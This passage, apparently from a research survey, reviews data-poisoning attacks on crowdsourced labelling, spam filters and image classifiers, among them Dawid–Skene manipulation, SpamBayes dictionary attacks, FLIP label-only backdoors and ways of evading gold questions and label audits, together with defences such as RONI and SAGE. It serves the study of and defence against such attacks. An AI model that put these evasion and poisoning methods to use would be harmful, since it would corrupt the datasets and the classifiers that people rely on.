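|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | spam | spam |
| 2 | 0.7 | spam | not spam |
| 3 | 0.3 | not spam | spam |
| 4 | 0.1 | not spam | not spam |

Worker A's α is (0.9 + 0.7) ÷ 2.0 = 0.8, and worker B's is (0.9 + 0.3) ÷ 2.0 = 0.6. Their β values are also 0.8 and 0.6, and p is 0.5. If A calls a fifth message spam and B disagrees, A₁ is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.16 and A₀ is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.06, so the message has a 73 percent probability of being spam. The two steps alternate until the values barely change, and every message above 50 percent is labeled spam.

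Logarithms turn the products into a weighted vote. If a worker's α and β both equal r, which we can call the worker's rating, each answer moves the log-odds of the label by ln(r ÷ (1 − r)):

| Rating | Weight of one answer |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 |

The model gives no weight to a worker who guesses and a negative weight to one who is nearly always wrong, which reverses that worker's answers. Attackers who lie every time therefore achieve little, or even help the operator, as long as there are enough honest workers for the model to detect the lies.

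### How an attacker exploits a good rating

One worker with a rating of 0.9 adds 2.20 to the log-odds, while five workers with ratings of 0.6 together add only 2.03. If the first worker labels a message spam and the other five disagree, the model gives a 54 percent probability that it is spam. This is reasonable if the worker is equally reliable on every message. But the model uses the same rating for every message, so an attacker can get a high rating by labeling easy messages correctly, then use it to outweigh other workers on contested ones.

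Suppose three honest workers with ratings of 0.8 split two to one in favour of the right label. Their answers add up to 1.39 for that label. An attacker with a rating of 0.9 who votes for the wrong label adds 2.20 against the right one, and the label changes. The next worker step treats the attacker's lie as probably correct and lowers the ratings of the two honest workers who were right.

A successful lie therefore corrupts a label and also increases the weight of the account's answers. For example, an account might give 100 answers, 80 honest and 20 false. Assuming for simplicity that the model is certain of every label and agrees with all the honest answers, the account's rating is 0.8 if every lie fails. If ten of the lies succeed, the rating rises to 0.9, and the weight of each answer rises from 1.39 to 2.20.

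### An attack on three recorded datasets

Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, turned this weakness into an optimisation problem. Their attacker controls a few workers and chooses all their answers so as to maximise

number of labels changed + λ × (sum of α + β over the attacker's workers).

The Dawid–Skene model estimates the labels and parameters in this expression from all the answers, honest and false. The problem therefore has two levels, because the attacker must work out how the model would respond to a set of false answers before scoring it. The constant λ sets the value of good ratings relative to changed labels. Miao and colleagues used λ = 1, so perfect ratings for one malicious worker count as much as two changed labels.

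The attack proceeds as follows:

1. Choose initial false answers and run the Dawid–Skene model on the full set of answers.
2. Hold the model's estimates fixed and adjust each false answer slightly in the direction that raises the attacker's total. For this purpose an answer can be any number between 0 and 1, and a smooth curve replaces the yes-or-no count of changed labels.
3. Repeat both steps until the false answers barely move, then round each to 0 or 1.

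This procedure can stop at an effective set of false answers without finding the most effective one, so a more thorough attacker might do more damage.

Miao and colleagues compared it with two simpler attacks. In one, the malicious workers answer at random. In the other, the attacker runs the model on the honest answers and has every malicious worker contradict every resulting label. In the main test, each malicious worker labelled as many randomly chosen items as the average honest worker did, and the researchers averaged the results over 50 runs. At the highest share of malicious workers they tried, 27 percent, the optimised attack had these effects:

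| Question put to the workers | Items | Honest workers | Honest labels per item | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this face show a smile of real enjoyment? | 2,134 | 64 | 8.3 | nearly 50% |
| Do these two descriptions refer to the same product? | 8,315 | 176 | 3 | at most about 30% |
| Is this tweet positive about the company? | 1,000 | 85 | 20 | at most about 2% |

On the smile dataset, the operator would have done about as well by choosing each label at random. The two simpler attacks had only a marginal effect there.

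Even two malicious workers, each giving 250 labels, changed more than 10 percent of the smile labels (over 213). Their 500 false answers amounted to less than 3 percent of the 17,729 honest ones. Some of the changed labels may belong to images that neither attacker saw, because false answers also affect how honest workers are rated.

The model failed to identify the attackers. When 5 percent of workers were malicious, those following the optimised strategy received higher α and β than honest workers. Workers who answered at random scored around 0.5, and those who always contradicted the honest result scored very low.

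Miao and colleagues counted the labels that an attack changed, and this number can differ considerably from the number of wrong labels. If 80 percent of the original labels were right and an attack changed half of all labels, whether or not they were right, accuracy would fall by 30 points to 50 percent. An attack on items that honest workers disagree about may reduce accuracy even less per changed label, since the original labels for those items are the most likely to be wrong.

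### Why the sentiment labels held up

Redundancy, the number of workers who label each item, is one possible reason for the large difference between datasets. When attackers make up a small enough share of a crowd, more votes per item make the honest side more likely to win, as with majority voting. Higher redundancy did not lower the proportion of false labels, because each attacker labelled as much as an average honest worker. In all three datasets, the 27 percent test added roughly one false answer for every three honest ones.

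The product and sentiment datasets offer the better comparison because their honest workers were similarly reliable, averaging about 0.79 for products and 0.80 for sentiment, according to Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues (2020) in *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks*. The attack changed far more labels in the product dataset, which had three honest answers per item, than in the sentiment dataset, which had 20. But the datasets also differ in class balance, as 88 percent of the product pairs are negative, compared with 52 percent of the tweets.

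The smile dataset suffered more than the product dataset despite having nearly three times as many labels per item, so redundancy alone cannot explain the difference. It is hard to judge whether a smile shows real enjoyment, and disagreement among honest workers may have let the attackers change more of the pooled answers. Separating these causes would require varying the number of honest answers per item within one dataset, which Miao and colleagues did not do.

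### What the attacker has to see

In the main tests, the attacker knows the aggregation method and sees every honest answer. Miao and colleagues justify this as a worst case and suggest that an attacker might eavesdrop on the connection between workers and the platform.

They also simulated attackers who saw the honest answers to only some items, from 30 percent upwards, and labelled only those items. With 3 percent malicious workers, the optimised attack still did better than the simple ones, and its advantage grew as the attacker saw more. Even with full knowledge, the damage was limited to at most about 12 percent of smile labels, 2 percent of product labels and 1 percent of sentiment labels.

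In 2023, Chen, Yang and colleagues, in *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing*, dropped the other assumption, that the attacker knows which aggregation method the operator uses. Their attacker designs the attack against a substitute method. This can work because many methods have the same structure. Chen and colleagues proved that majority voting, weighted majority voting and the Dawid–Skene model all follow one formula, in which each answer adds weight to the possible labels and the label with the largest total is chosen. The methods differ only in how they set the weights.

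Their attacker also chooses which items to label, within a fixed budget of answers, and so can concentrate on items where honest workers disagree. Chen and colleagues measured success as the share of originally correct labels that became wrong, which is more informative than the share of labels that changed.

They tested substitutes against eight aggregation methods, with five malicious workers who each labelled half of the items. The best substitutes were the Dawid–Skene model and ZenCrowd, a simpler version with one accuracy figure per worker. Attacks designed against these two had the following average success over the eight methods. The third column follows from the sizes of the datasets:

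| Dataset | Attackers' share of workers | Attackers' share of answers | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events in a text | 6.2% | 20% | 26% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 3.0% | 20% | 41% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 5.6% | 11% | 11% |
| Matching products | 2.8% | 45% | 55% |

The few attackers each gave about 4,160 answers on the product dataset, 29 times as many as the average honest worker. If the operator had limited the number of answers per account, the attack would have required many more accounts.

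The choice of substitute mattered a great deal. Attacks designed against majority voting or its weighted version corrupted at most 6 percent of correct labels when the operator used the Dawid–Skene model. Majority voting does not rate workers, so an attacker who plans against it has no reason to earn a good rating.

Chen and colleagues still let the attacker see all the honest answers in these tests. In a separate test, the attackers saw the answers to only 30 percent of items and labelled only that many. There were five attackers on three of the datasets and one on the product dataset, and the operator used weighted majority voting. The success rate fell to 1.84 percent on the order of events, 1.39 percent on sentence inference, 0.16 percent on sentiment and 0.30 percent on products. The first figure amounts to about eight items, and the third to one or two. Miao and colleagues' attack did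 even worse under these conditions. The two tests also differed in other ways, so limited knowledge is not the only possible reason for the drop. Even so, the figures give little support to the idea that a few attackers can seriously distort the pooled results when they cannot see most of the honest answers.

Tahmasebian and colleagues compared eight aggregation methods, including majority voting, the Dawid–Skene model and a neural network. In one of their simulated attacks, the attacker knows only which tasks the malicious workers were assigned, not what the honest workers answered. The malicious workers answer some tasks correctly to disguise themselves and lie on the others.

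Accounts can defeat the Dawid–Skene model by coordinating their lies, because the model assumes that workers make their mistakes independently. Lying at random is not enough, since an account that lies on a random fifth of its items looks exactly like an honest worker who is right 80 percent of the time, and the model weights it appropriately. But if five accounts, each with a rating of 0.8, lie on the same fifth of their items, their answers on those items add 5 × 1.386 = 6.93 in favour of the wrong label. This outweighs four honest workers with the same rating who all give the right one. The attacker does not need to know honest answers, but must get several accounts assigned to the same item.

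An attacker could also guess from the items themselves which ones honest workers will find hard. Anyone who can do the labelling task can probably make a fair guess, but neither Miao and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested such an attacker.

### Attacks on numerical answers

Some operators ask for a number, such as the strength of an emotion or tomorrow's temperature. The aggregation methods for this purpose also give more weight to workers who agree with the result. In one of them, known as CRH, the result for each item is a weighted average, and a worker's weight is

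ln(all workers' total squared distance from the results ÷ this worker's squared distance from the results).

As in the Dawid–Skene model, the method computes results from weights and weights from results until both settle.

*Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) adapted the two-level attack to CRH and to a related method based on each worker's variance. The attacker selects target items and tries to move their results as far as possible. Each false value must lie between the lowest and highest honest values for that item, so that it is not an outlier. Where the attacker has little chance of moving a result, the malicious workers give ordinary values to gain weight they can use on other items. When 20 percent of the workers were malicious, they ended up with higher weights than the honest ones.

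One test used 700 short texts that 38 workers had rated for emotion on a scale from −100 to 100, with ten ratings per text. When 10 percent of workers were malicious, the average squared error on 60 target texts reached 93.69, which corresponds to a typical shift of about 9.7 points on the 200-point scale. A shift of that size is noticeable but would seldom turn a strong emotion into its opposite. The attack did more damage than having malicious workers give random values or always give the highest honest value.

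Fang and colleagues also tested attackers who saw only some of the honest values for each target. These attackers estimated the honest result by repeatedly resampling the values they had and averaging the outcomes. The damage increased with the share of values they could see. Full knowledge is a realistic assumption for weather stations that publish their readings.

They proposed two defences. One, the median of weighted averages, sorts the values for an item, divides them into groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages. For example, if seven honest workers give 10, 12, 14, 20, 21, 22 and 40, and two attackers copy the highest value, the attackers raise the equally weighted average from 19.9 to 24.3. The defence divides the nine values into three groups of three, with averages of 12, 21 and 40, and returns the median, 21.

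The other defence removes the workers whose absence would change the results most. It did better in the tests, but it relied on knowing that an attack was under way and how many workers were malicious, and operators rarely have that information. It removes exactly that number of workers, so it removes one honest worker for every attacker it misses.

Both defences reduced the error considerably, though not always to a low level. With 30 percent malicious workers, the median defence still had an average squared error of 14.57 on a set of temperature forecasts, equivalent to about 3.8 degrees. The attacks in these tests were designed against the undefended methods. An adaptive attacker would choose false values to get around the grouping or the removal rule, and might do more harm.

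### Gold questions and how attackers can recognise them

The Dawid–Skene model rates workers against labels that their own answers helped to produce, so a false answer that changes a label can improve a worker's rating. Gold questions avoid this circularity because their correct answers are already known. When Chen and colleagues gave each simulated worker ten gold questions, workers who followed Miao and colleagues' strategy scored far below honest workers, even though the same strategy had earned good ratings under the Dawid–Skene model.

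Chen and colleagues' own attackers were harder to catch:

| Dataset | Attackers' average score | Honest workers' average score |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Sentence inference | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Sentiment | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Products | 0.91 | 0.79 |

On two datasets the attackers scored better than honest workers, so no pass mark would have helped. On the other two they scored worse, but a ten-question test is too short to show this reliably. If an honest worker is right 84 percent of the time, the standard deviation of their score is 12 percentage points, which is more than the difference between the groups. With 100 questions it would be under 4 points, and the operator could begin to tell the groups apart.

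These attackers did not know which questions were gold. Real workers may be able to find out by comparing the questions they receive, because operators tend to reuse a small stock of gold questions. Suppose 500 workers label 10,000 messages, with five workers to a message, so that each labels 100. Each worker also answers ten gold questions, drawn at random from a stock of 20. An attacker with ten accounts lists every question that at least three of them have received. Each gold question has a 95 percent chance of being listed, so the list will contain about 19 of the 20. An ordinary message is listed only if at least three of its five labellers are the attacker's accounts, which on average happens to fewer than one of the 10,000. The attacker can then answer the listed questions correctly and lie on the rest.

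To prevent this, the operator could show each gold question to only five workers, the same number who see each ordinary message. That would require 1,000 gold questions instead of 20, and someone trustworthy would have to label them all.

### Testing groups of accounts

An operator can learn more from each gold question by testing several linked accounts together. In *Sybil Defense in Crowdsourcing Platforms* (2017), Yuan, Li and colleagues proposed a defense against Sybil accounts that one attacker runs as robots. The robots all give the same answer to a given question, apart from occasional random changes meant to hide the pattern.

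The method first measures how similar each pair of workers is. Every question that both have answered counts +1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree. The average of these values is then multiplied by a reliability factor that rises from 0 towards 1 with the number of shared questions, n:

reliability = 2 ÷ (1 + θ⁻ⁿ) − 1.

Yuan and colleagues give the example of θ = 1.3, which makes the factor 0.13 for one shared question and 0.86 for ten. This prevents a single chance agreement from linking two unrelated workers.

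Suppose there are two possible answers and each pair of workers shares ten questions. Two honest workers who are each right 80 percent of the time agree on 68 percent of questions, which gives a similarity of (0.68 − 0.32) × 0.86 = 0.31. Two robots that each follow the common script 90 percent of the time agree on 82 percent and have a similarity of 0.55. If the script is unrelated to the correct answers, a robot and an honest worker agree half the time and have a similarity of 0. The method repeatedly merges the most similar groups. It stops when the remaining similarities fall below a threshold slightly above the expected similarity between robots and honest workers, so the two end up in separate groups.

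The operator then scatters a few gold questions among the workers and scores each group by the majority of its members' answers. One gold question provides evidence about the whole group, so the operator needs fewer than if they tested every worker separately. Yuan and colleagues reported that the method identified Sybil workers effectively on real datasets.

They explicitly left out strategic attackers, who can evade the method. An account that lies on a random fifth of its questions agrees with honest workers as often as they agree with one another. Its similarity to them is 0.31, so the method would place it in the honest group, and that group would pass the gold questions. Yuan and colleagues concluded that operators cannot catch such attackers by analysing answers alone and need other information, such as user profiles.

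## Experiments that train classifiers on false labels, and tests of label cleaning

The simulated attacks on aggregation end with a set of labels, some of them wrong. To measure how corrupted data affects a classifier, researchers train one on it and count its errors. They insert the bad examples themselves, so the experiments usually don't show how an attacker would get them into the training set.

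### Correct labels that ruin a spam filter

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads. Their attacker only sends email, and can write any message body but has little control over the headers. Recipients correctly label every attack message as spam. The operator then retrains the filter on everyone's mail, for example once a week.

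SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1:

score(word) = share of spam with the word ÷ (share of spam with the word + share of good mail with the word).

The filter gives each word a score from 0, which indicates good mail, to 1, which indicates spam. If only a few messages contain a word, the filter pulls its score towards a preset default. To judge a new message, the filter takes up to 150 words whose scores are furthest from 0.5, ignores any between 0.4 and 0.6, and combines the rest into a total between 0 and 1. By default, a total of up to 0.15 counts as good mail, one above 0.9 as spam, and anything in between as "unsure".

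In the dictionary attack, each message contains tens of thousands of words. Once the operator trains on it, the filter counts one more spam message for every word on the list. Suppose the training set has 5,000 good messages and 5,000 spam messages, and the attacker adds 101 more. Leaving out the correction for rare words, the formula gives these scores:

| Good messages with the word | Spam messages with the word | Score before | Score after |
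|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 250 | 10 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |

The evidence from a very common word hardly changes, but a specialist term that had appeared only in good mail becomes strong evidence of spam. Most good messages contain a few such terms.

Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on a training set of this size, using real mail from a public collection. With 101 attack messages built from the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet discussion groups, the filter misclassified 36 percent of good mail as spam or unsure. A list of 98,568 words from an English dictionary did less damage because it lacked slang and common misspellings. The attack barely affected how the filter treated spam. The spammer wants users to lose so much good mail that they switch off the filter and then see the spammer's advertisements.

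The attack messages made up 1 percent of the training messages but far more than 1 percent of the text. At 2 percent of messages, the Usenet version of the attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. In *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) suggested limiting the number of words the filter learns from any one message. He also pointed out that researchers had described a very similar attack in 2004, and that he had not seen spammers use it since.

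A second attack, which Nelson and colleagues call focused, is meant to block one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker guesses words that the bid will contain and sends spam that includes them. Nelson and colleagues targeted 20 good messages and added 300 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000. When the attacker guessed 30 percent of a target's words, the filter classified 60 percent of the targets as spam or unsure. With 100 attack messages and half of the words guessed, it classified 32 percent as spam or unsure. The attack messages do not need a huge word list, so a limit on length would not stop them.

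Other filters share the weakness to some degree. According to *Availability Attack Case Study* (2019), BogoFilter, the Thunderbird email program's spam filter, and SpamAssassin's learning component all use the same algorithm. The damage would depend on how much weight each program gives to the learned score, which SpamAssassin, for example, combines with other checks.

### Testing a message before learning from it

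Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which measures how much each message harms the filter. The operator draws 20 messages at random, trains a small filter on them and tests it on 50 others. The operator then adds the suspect message to the 20, retrains and tests again. After five such draws, the operator rejects the message if it caused too many extra errors on average.

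In the test, every dictionary message reduced the number of good messages that the small filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average. The most harmful of 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by 4.4. A cutoff between these values therefore caught all the attack messages and rejected no ordinary ones. Nelson and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and it did not test an attacker who adapts to the defense. An attacker who knew the cutoff could try sending more messages with shorter word lists, so that each message did less harm.

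RONI failed against the focused attack because a message that names a rival's products harms only the rival's future bid, which is not among the 50 test messages.

The other defence adjusts the filter's thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both good mail and spam, so new thresholds might still separate the two. The operator trains the filter on half of the mail and uses the other half to choose the thresholds. This kept good mail out of the spam folder at every strength of attack. But even when attack messages made up only 1 percent of the mail, nearly all spam landed in the "unsure" category, and users would have had to sort it themselves.

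A later defence gives the filter a second category of spam to learn. In *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks Against Naive Bayes* (2018), the filter put almost all the attack messages in this second category, and the word scores for ordinary spam hardly changed. Accuracy stayed at around 90 percent with up to 100,000 attack messages, while a standard naive Bayes filter's accuracy fell rapidly after about 20,000. The method depends on attack mail forming a recognisable group separate from ordinary spam.

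### Bad examples that pass as normal

Many cleaning methods delete anomalous training examples, such as those that lie far from the others or that a trained classifier fits poorly. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed three attacks to get past such methods. The defences they tested included checks based on nearest neighbours, on how poorly the classifier fits each example, and on the main directions in which the data vary.

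Koh and colleagues raised a classifier's error rate on a set of Enron emails from 3 to 24 percent by adding 3 percent poisoned data. The error rate on IMDB film reviews, which the classifier sorted into positive and negative, rose from 12 to 29 percent. Many earlier attacks did not account for data cleaning and had little effect once the defences were in place.

Attackers can hide false examples by placing them close together. Suppose a program deletes any example whose 20 nearest neighbours mostly carry a different label. It will delete a single false example among good ones. But if the attacker places 60 nearly identical false examples at the same spot, each one's 20 nearest neighbours will share its label, and the program will keep them all. The classifier will also tend to fit these 60 examples because their labels match, so they no longer stand out as hard to fit. *Not All Poisons are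 Created Equal* (2022) gives the same general explanation, that anomaly detectors are built on the assumption that poisoned examples are far from clean ones, which an attacker can make false.

These attackers supply whole examples. An attacker who can only change labels cannot alter the examples' features, but can sometimes evade detection without doing so. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) reports that outlier detection also has trouble with simple label flipping, because the altered examples closely resemble real data.

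Under Kearns and Li's assumptions, a learner with unlimited computing power can keep its error to about 12 percent when an attacker controls 3 percent of the examples. The error on the Enron data was twice that, at 24 percent, and although real email does not satisfy all of their assumptions, the comparison suggests that much of the damage came from the particular classifiers and cleaning methods rather than from a limit that applies to every learner.

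### How few labels can change one decision

An attacker may want to change only one decision, such as whether a bank's classifier approves a particular loan. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) examines how many training labels an attacker must change to reverse one decision of a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features. In one example, changing the labels of two handwritten zeros to "4" made a linear classifier read a third zero as a 4.

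Gupta and colleagues proved that finding the exact minimum number of label changes is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They therefore calculate upper and lower bounds. For the upper bound, they add many copies of the target to the training data with the label the attacker wants and train a classifier on the result. If it gives the target that label, they count the original examples it misclassifies. An attacker who changes exactly those labels produces a dataset that this classifier fits perfectly. For the lower bound, they split the data into small parts, solve each part exactly and add up the results.

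They then changed the labels found by the first method, trained new classifiers and checked how often the target received the attacker's label. These are averages for six of their 15 datasets:

| Task | Training examples | Labels changed | Share | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0 or 4 | 1,404 | 11 | 0.8% | 17% |
| Letters, D or O | 1,335 | 38 | 2.9% | 55% |
| Essay scores (BERT text features) | 11,678 | 351 | 3.0% | 22% |
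| Census income | 80,136 | 2,542 | 3.2% | 33% |
| Clothing, pullover or shirt | 10,800 | 1,390 | 12.9% | 98% |
| Loan applications | 11,200 | 3,548 | 31.7% | 93% |

When a few label changes seemed to be enough, they usually failed. The method finds labels that some linear rule can fit while misjudging the target, but many other rules may fit almost as well, and the operator's training program may produce one of those. The attacker in this study does not know how the operator trains the classifier, so cannot rule this out. The two zeros are therefore an example of what is possible, and most digits would be harder to attack.

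The lower ends of the ranges are seldom useful. For the digits, the lower end averaged 0.03 labels, so the true average minimum could be anywhere from almost none to 11. Operators cannot conclude from these figures that a dataset is safe.

### A backdoor made entirely of false labels

To plant a backdoor in an image classifier, attackers traditionally put a trigger on some training images and change their labels as well. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, showed that labels alone can be enough. They name crowdsourced annotation as one situation in which an attacker might control labels but not images. Their attack, FLIP, starts from the classifier the attacker would like the operator to have and works back to the labels:

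1. The attacker makes a private copy of the dataset with a conventional backdoor, in which some images carry the trigger and a false label. The attacker trains "expert" classifiers on this copy. A classifier's parameters change at every step of training, and the attacker records the path they take.
2. The attacker returns to the unaltered images and gives each one an adjustable score for every class. A program tunes these scores until a classifier trained on the unaltered images follows nearly the same path as the experts. This is called trajectory matching.
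3. A dataset needs one label per image. For each image, the attacker subtracts the score of the correct class from the highest score of any wrong class. The images with the largest differences get that wrong class as their label, and all others keep the correct one.

The trigger never appears in the operator's training data, but the false labels steer the classifier's parameters towards those of the expert models, which learned to react to the trigger.

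Jha and colleagues tested FLIP on three image datasets and four types of neural network. One dataset was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. When FLIP changed 2 percent of the CIFAR-10 labels, the attack succeeded on 99.4 percent of images with the trigger, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.8 percent.

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, repeated the attack with 3 percent of the labels, or 1,500. The trigger was a faint wave pattern over the whole image. The classifier then classified 99.7 percent of trucks with this pattern as deer. Its ordinary accuracy was 89.5 percent, compared with 92.6 percent after training on correct labels. A second trigger, a small patch in one corner, worked 32.4 percent of the time. The published figure is 99.9 percent, but the original experiment used patches in all four corners,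 so the two results are not directly comparable.

Dey and Islam's experiment starts from finished labels and includes no crowd. In a real annotation project, the attacker would have to change the pooled answer on 1,500 particular images. In the truck attack, 1,297 of the false labels were on pictures of trucks and 1,209 were "deer". Honest workers rarely confuse the two, so collecting several answers per image would make this attack much harder. A project that collected only one answer per image would lack this protection, though the attacker's accounts would still need to receive the right images.

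### Checking labels with features the attacker could not influence

A simple label audit compares each image's label with those of the 20 most similar images and calculates the share that differ. An image of a dog labelled "cat" should score high, because most of the images similar to it are labelled "dog".

The result depends on how the program measures similarity. Dey and Islam attacked CIFAR-10 so that the classifier would call dogs with the trigger "cat". They then ran the same neighbour check on features from three sources:

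| Source of the features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the attacked labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, a public image model trained without labels | 0.967 |
| The same type of classifier trained on correct labels | 0.995 |

AUROC is another name for the AUC introduced earlier, so guessing would score 0.5. For an audit, it is the chance that a randomly chosen false label is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half.

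The first classifier was useless for the check because it had learned to fit the false labels. To call the mislabelled dogs "cat", it had to give them features similar to cats' features, so most of their neighbours were also labelled "cat". An operator who already has correct labels does not need an audit, so the third row is only a control. It confirms that this type of classifier produces good features when nobody has tampered with its training.

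DINOv2 was not trained on this dataset's labels, so the attacker could not distort its features. However, its developers trained it on similar web images, and its features are good enough to classify 96.3 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly from their neighbours. Dey and Islam did not test medical scans, satellite images or other material on which it might do worse.

### What cleaning costs and what it leaves behind

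Several established defences search for traces of the attack inside a classifier trained on the suspect labels. The FLIP paper recommends one of them, SPECTRE. For each class, SPECTRE uses statistics that a few bad examples cannot easily distort to estimate what typical examples look like, then deletes the examples that deviate most.

Dey and Islam compared it with an audit based on DINOv2 features. Their audit calculates the average features of each class and treats an image as suspicious if another class's average matches it better than its own. False labels also affect these averages, so the program recalculates each one after leaving out the fifth of the class that is furthest from it. After deleting the suspicious images, Dey and Islam trained the classifier again, three times for each setting:

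| Attack and defence | Images deleted | Ordinary accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer, no defence | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer, class averages | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat, no defence | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat, class averages | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

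SPECTRE stopped the truck attack but deleted 20 percent of every class. The audit did slightly better after deleting 6 percent of the data. SPECTRE would need fewer deletions if the operator knew which class the attacker was targeting, but operators normally do not. SPECTRE also requires training the classifier twice, once to examine it and once on the cleaned data. The audit and one round of training together took about 8 percent longer than the training alone.

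After the audit, the attack still succeeded about a quarter of the time when the attacker wanted dogs classified as cats, cats as dogs, or cars as trucks. The rate for dogs was 24.3 percent, but some of that is ordinary confusion, since a classifier trained on correct labels also classifies 6.1 percent of dogs with the trigger as cats.

Dey and Islam suggest a way to tell in advance which classes are at risk. For example, the operator checks whether at least half of each dog image's neighbours are cats. If so, an attacker could relabel that image "cat" and the neighbour check would not flag it. There were 265 such dogs, 82 cats that could pass as dogs, 72 cars that could pass as trucks, and no trucks that could pass as deer. The count correctly separated the one attack that cleaning removed from the three it only reduced, but it did not predict how much of those three would remain. Of the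 90 possible pairs of classes, 29 have a count of zero, and Dey and Islam attacked only one of those 29.

### Why a better detection score can mean a worse classifier

Researchers often compare audits by AUROC, but the audit with the higher AUROC can remove fewer false labels. Suppose a dataset has 48,500 correct labels and 1,500 false ones, and the operator will delete the 2,000 examples ranked most suspicious. Audit A ranks 2,000 correct labels first, then all the false ones, then the remaining correct ones. Audit B ranks 1,350 false labels first and scatters the other 150 at random among the correct ones. A's AUROC is 0.96 and B's is 0.95, but deleting the top 2,000 examples in A's ranking removes none of the false labels, while doing the same with B's ranking removes at least 90 percent of them.

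An audit can have a high AUROC if it ranks false labels above most of the correct ones, even if the false labels are not near enough to the top for the operator to delete them. A precision–recall curve shows this problem because it plots the share of deletions that are justified against the share of false labels caught.

AUROC also ranked the two methods incorrectly in the dog-to-cat test. Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, scored 0.959, and the audit based on class averages scored 0.951. But when both deleted the same number of images, the attack succeeded 67.3 percent of the time after Confident Learning and 25.7 percent after the class-average audit. The area under the precision–recall curve ranked them correctly, at 0.353 for Confident Learning and 0.727 for the class-average audit.

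Even that measure was not always reliable. A refined version of the neighbour check scored better than the original on both measures, but left slightly more of the attack in place in both the truck and the dog tests. Researchers can check how well cleaning worked by retraining the classifier and testing it with the trigger they chose, but an operator does not know the trigger and must rely on results from attacks that others have simulated.

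### Attackers who know the audit

Dey and Islam also tested an attacker who had the audit's own scoring program and changed only labels whose suspicion scores would stay below a chosen limit. In the dog-to-cat attack, the audit based on class averages, which had done best until then, found 1.4 percent of the false labels selected to evade it, while the cruder neighbour check found 58.5 percent of them.

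The neighbour check is harder to evade because its score is coarse. With 20 neighbours, the score can take only 21 values, so an attacker cannot lower it by a small amount. At the same level of caution, the attacker could change 579 labels without triggering the audit based on class averages, but only five without triggering the neighbour check.

This advantage largely disappeared when Dey and Islam deleted 5 percent of the data and retrained the classifier. When the attacker had prepared for the audit based on class averages, the attack succeeded 24.2 percent of the time after that audit and 22.2 percent after the neighbour check, although the neighbour check had caught 45 percent of the false labels and the other audit 28 percent. With three training runs each, the difference in success rates could be chance. Cleaning by either method lowered the success rate by only 4 to 5 percentage points.

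Evasion also made the attack much weaker. These figures imply that the cautious attack would have succeeded less than 30 percent of the time without any cleaning, compared with 94.7 percent for the original. A better attack may be possible, because Dey and Islam's attacker selected from labels that FLIP had already proposed and did not rerun the optimisation to account for the audit.

### Searching from a few known examples

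A neighbour check on labels is less suited to subtly altered images with correct labels, the image version of the crafted spam messages. Human inspection is also little help in finding them. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which professional inspectors missed more than 86 percent of such images.

Their method, also called SAGE, starts from 22 CIFAR-10 images that an expert has examined closely. Twenty are clean, two from each class, and two are known to be poisoned. The program compares every other training image with these 22, using a feature extractor that Han and colleagues trained on a separate dataset. Each comparison has the weight e^(τ × similarity), where the constant τ controls how much the closest matches dominate. The estimated probability that an image is poisoned is the total weight of the two known poisons divided by the total weight of all 22 images.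 The program deletes the image if this probability is at least 0.5.

With τ = 13, for example, an image with a similarity of 0.9 to both known poisons and 0.6 to all the clean images gets an estimate of 0.83. If its similarity to the poisons is only 0.7, the estimate falls to 0.27. The calculation fits no parameters to the 22 examples, so it avoids the overfitting that would ruin an ordinary classifier trained on so few.

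Han and colleagues first tested SAGE against three attacks that aim to get one particular image misclassified, with 500 poisoned images in each dataset. SAGE found at least 480 of the poisoned images on average and deleted between 769 and 995 images in total. The attacks then succeeded in at most 5 percent of trials, whereas the strongest had succeeded in 95 to 100 percent without a defence. Another defence, EPIC, also reduced the success rate of one attack to 5 percent, but it deleted about 20,000 images, compared with about 900 for SAGE. Cleaning with SAGE lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.3 to 5.1 percentage points.

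Backdoors were harder to remove. Four attacks that had succeeded on 90 to 94 percent of images with the trigger still succeeded on 13 to 46 percent after cleaning.

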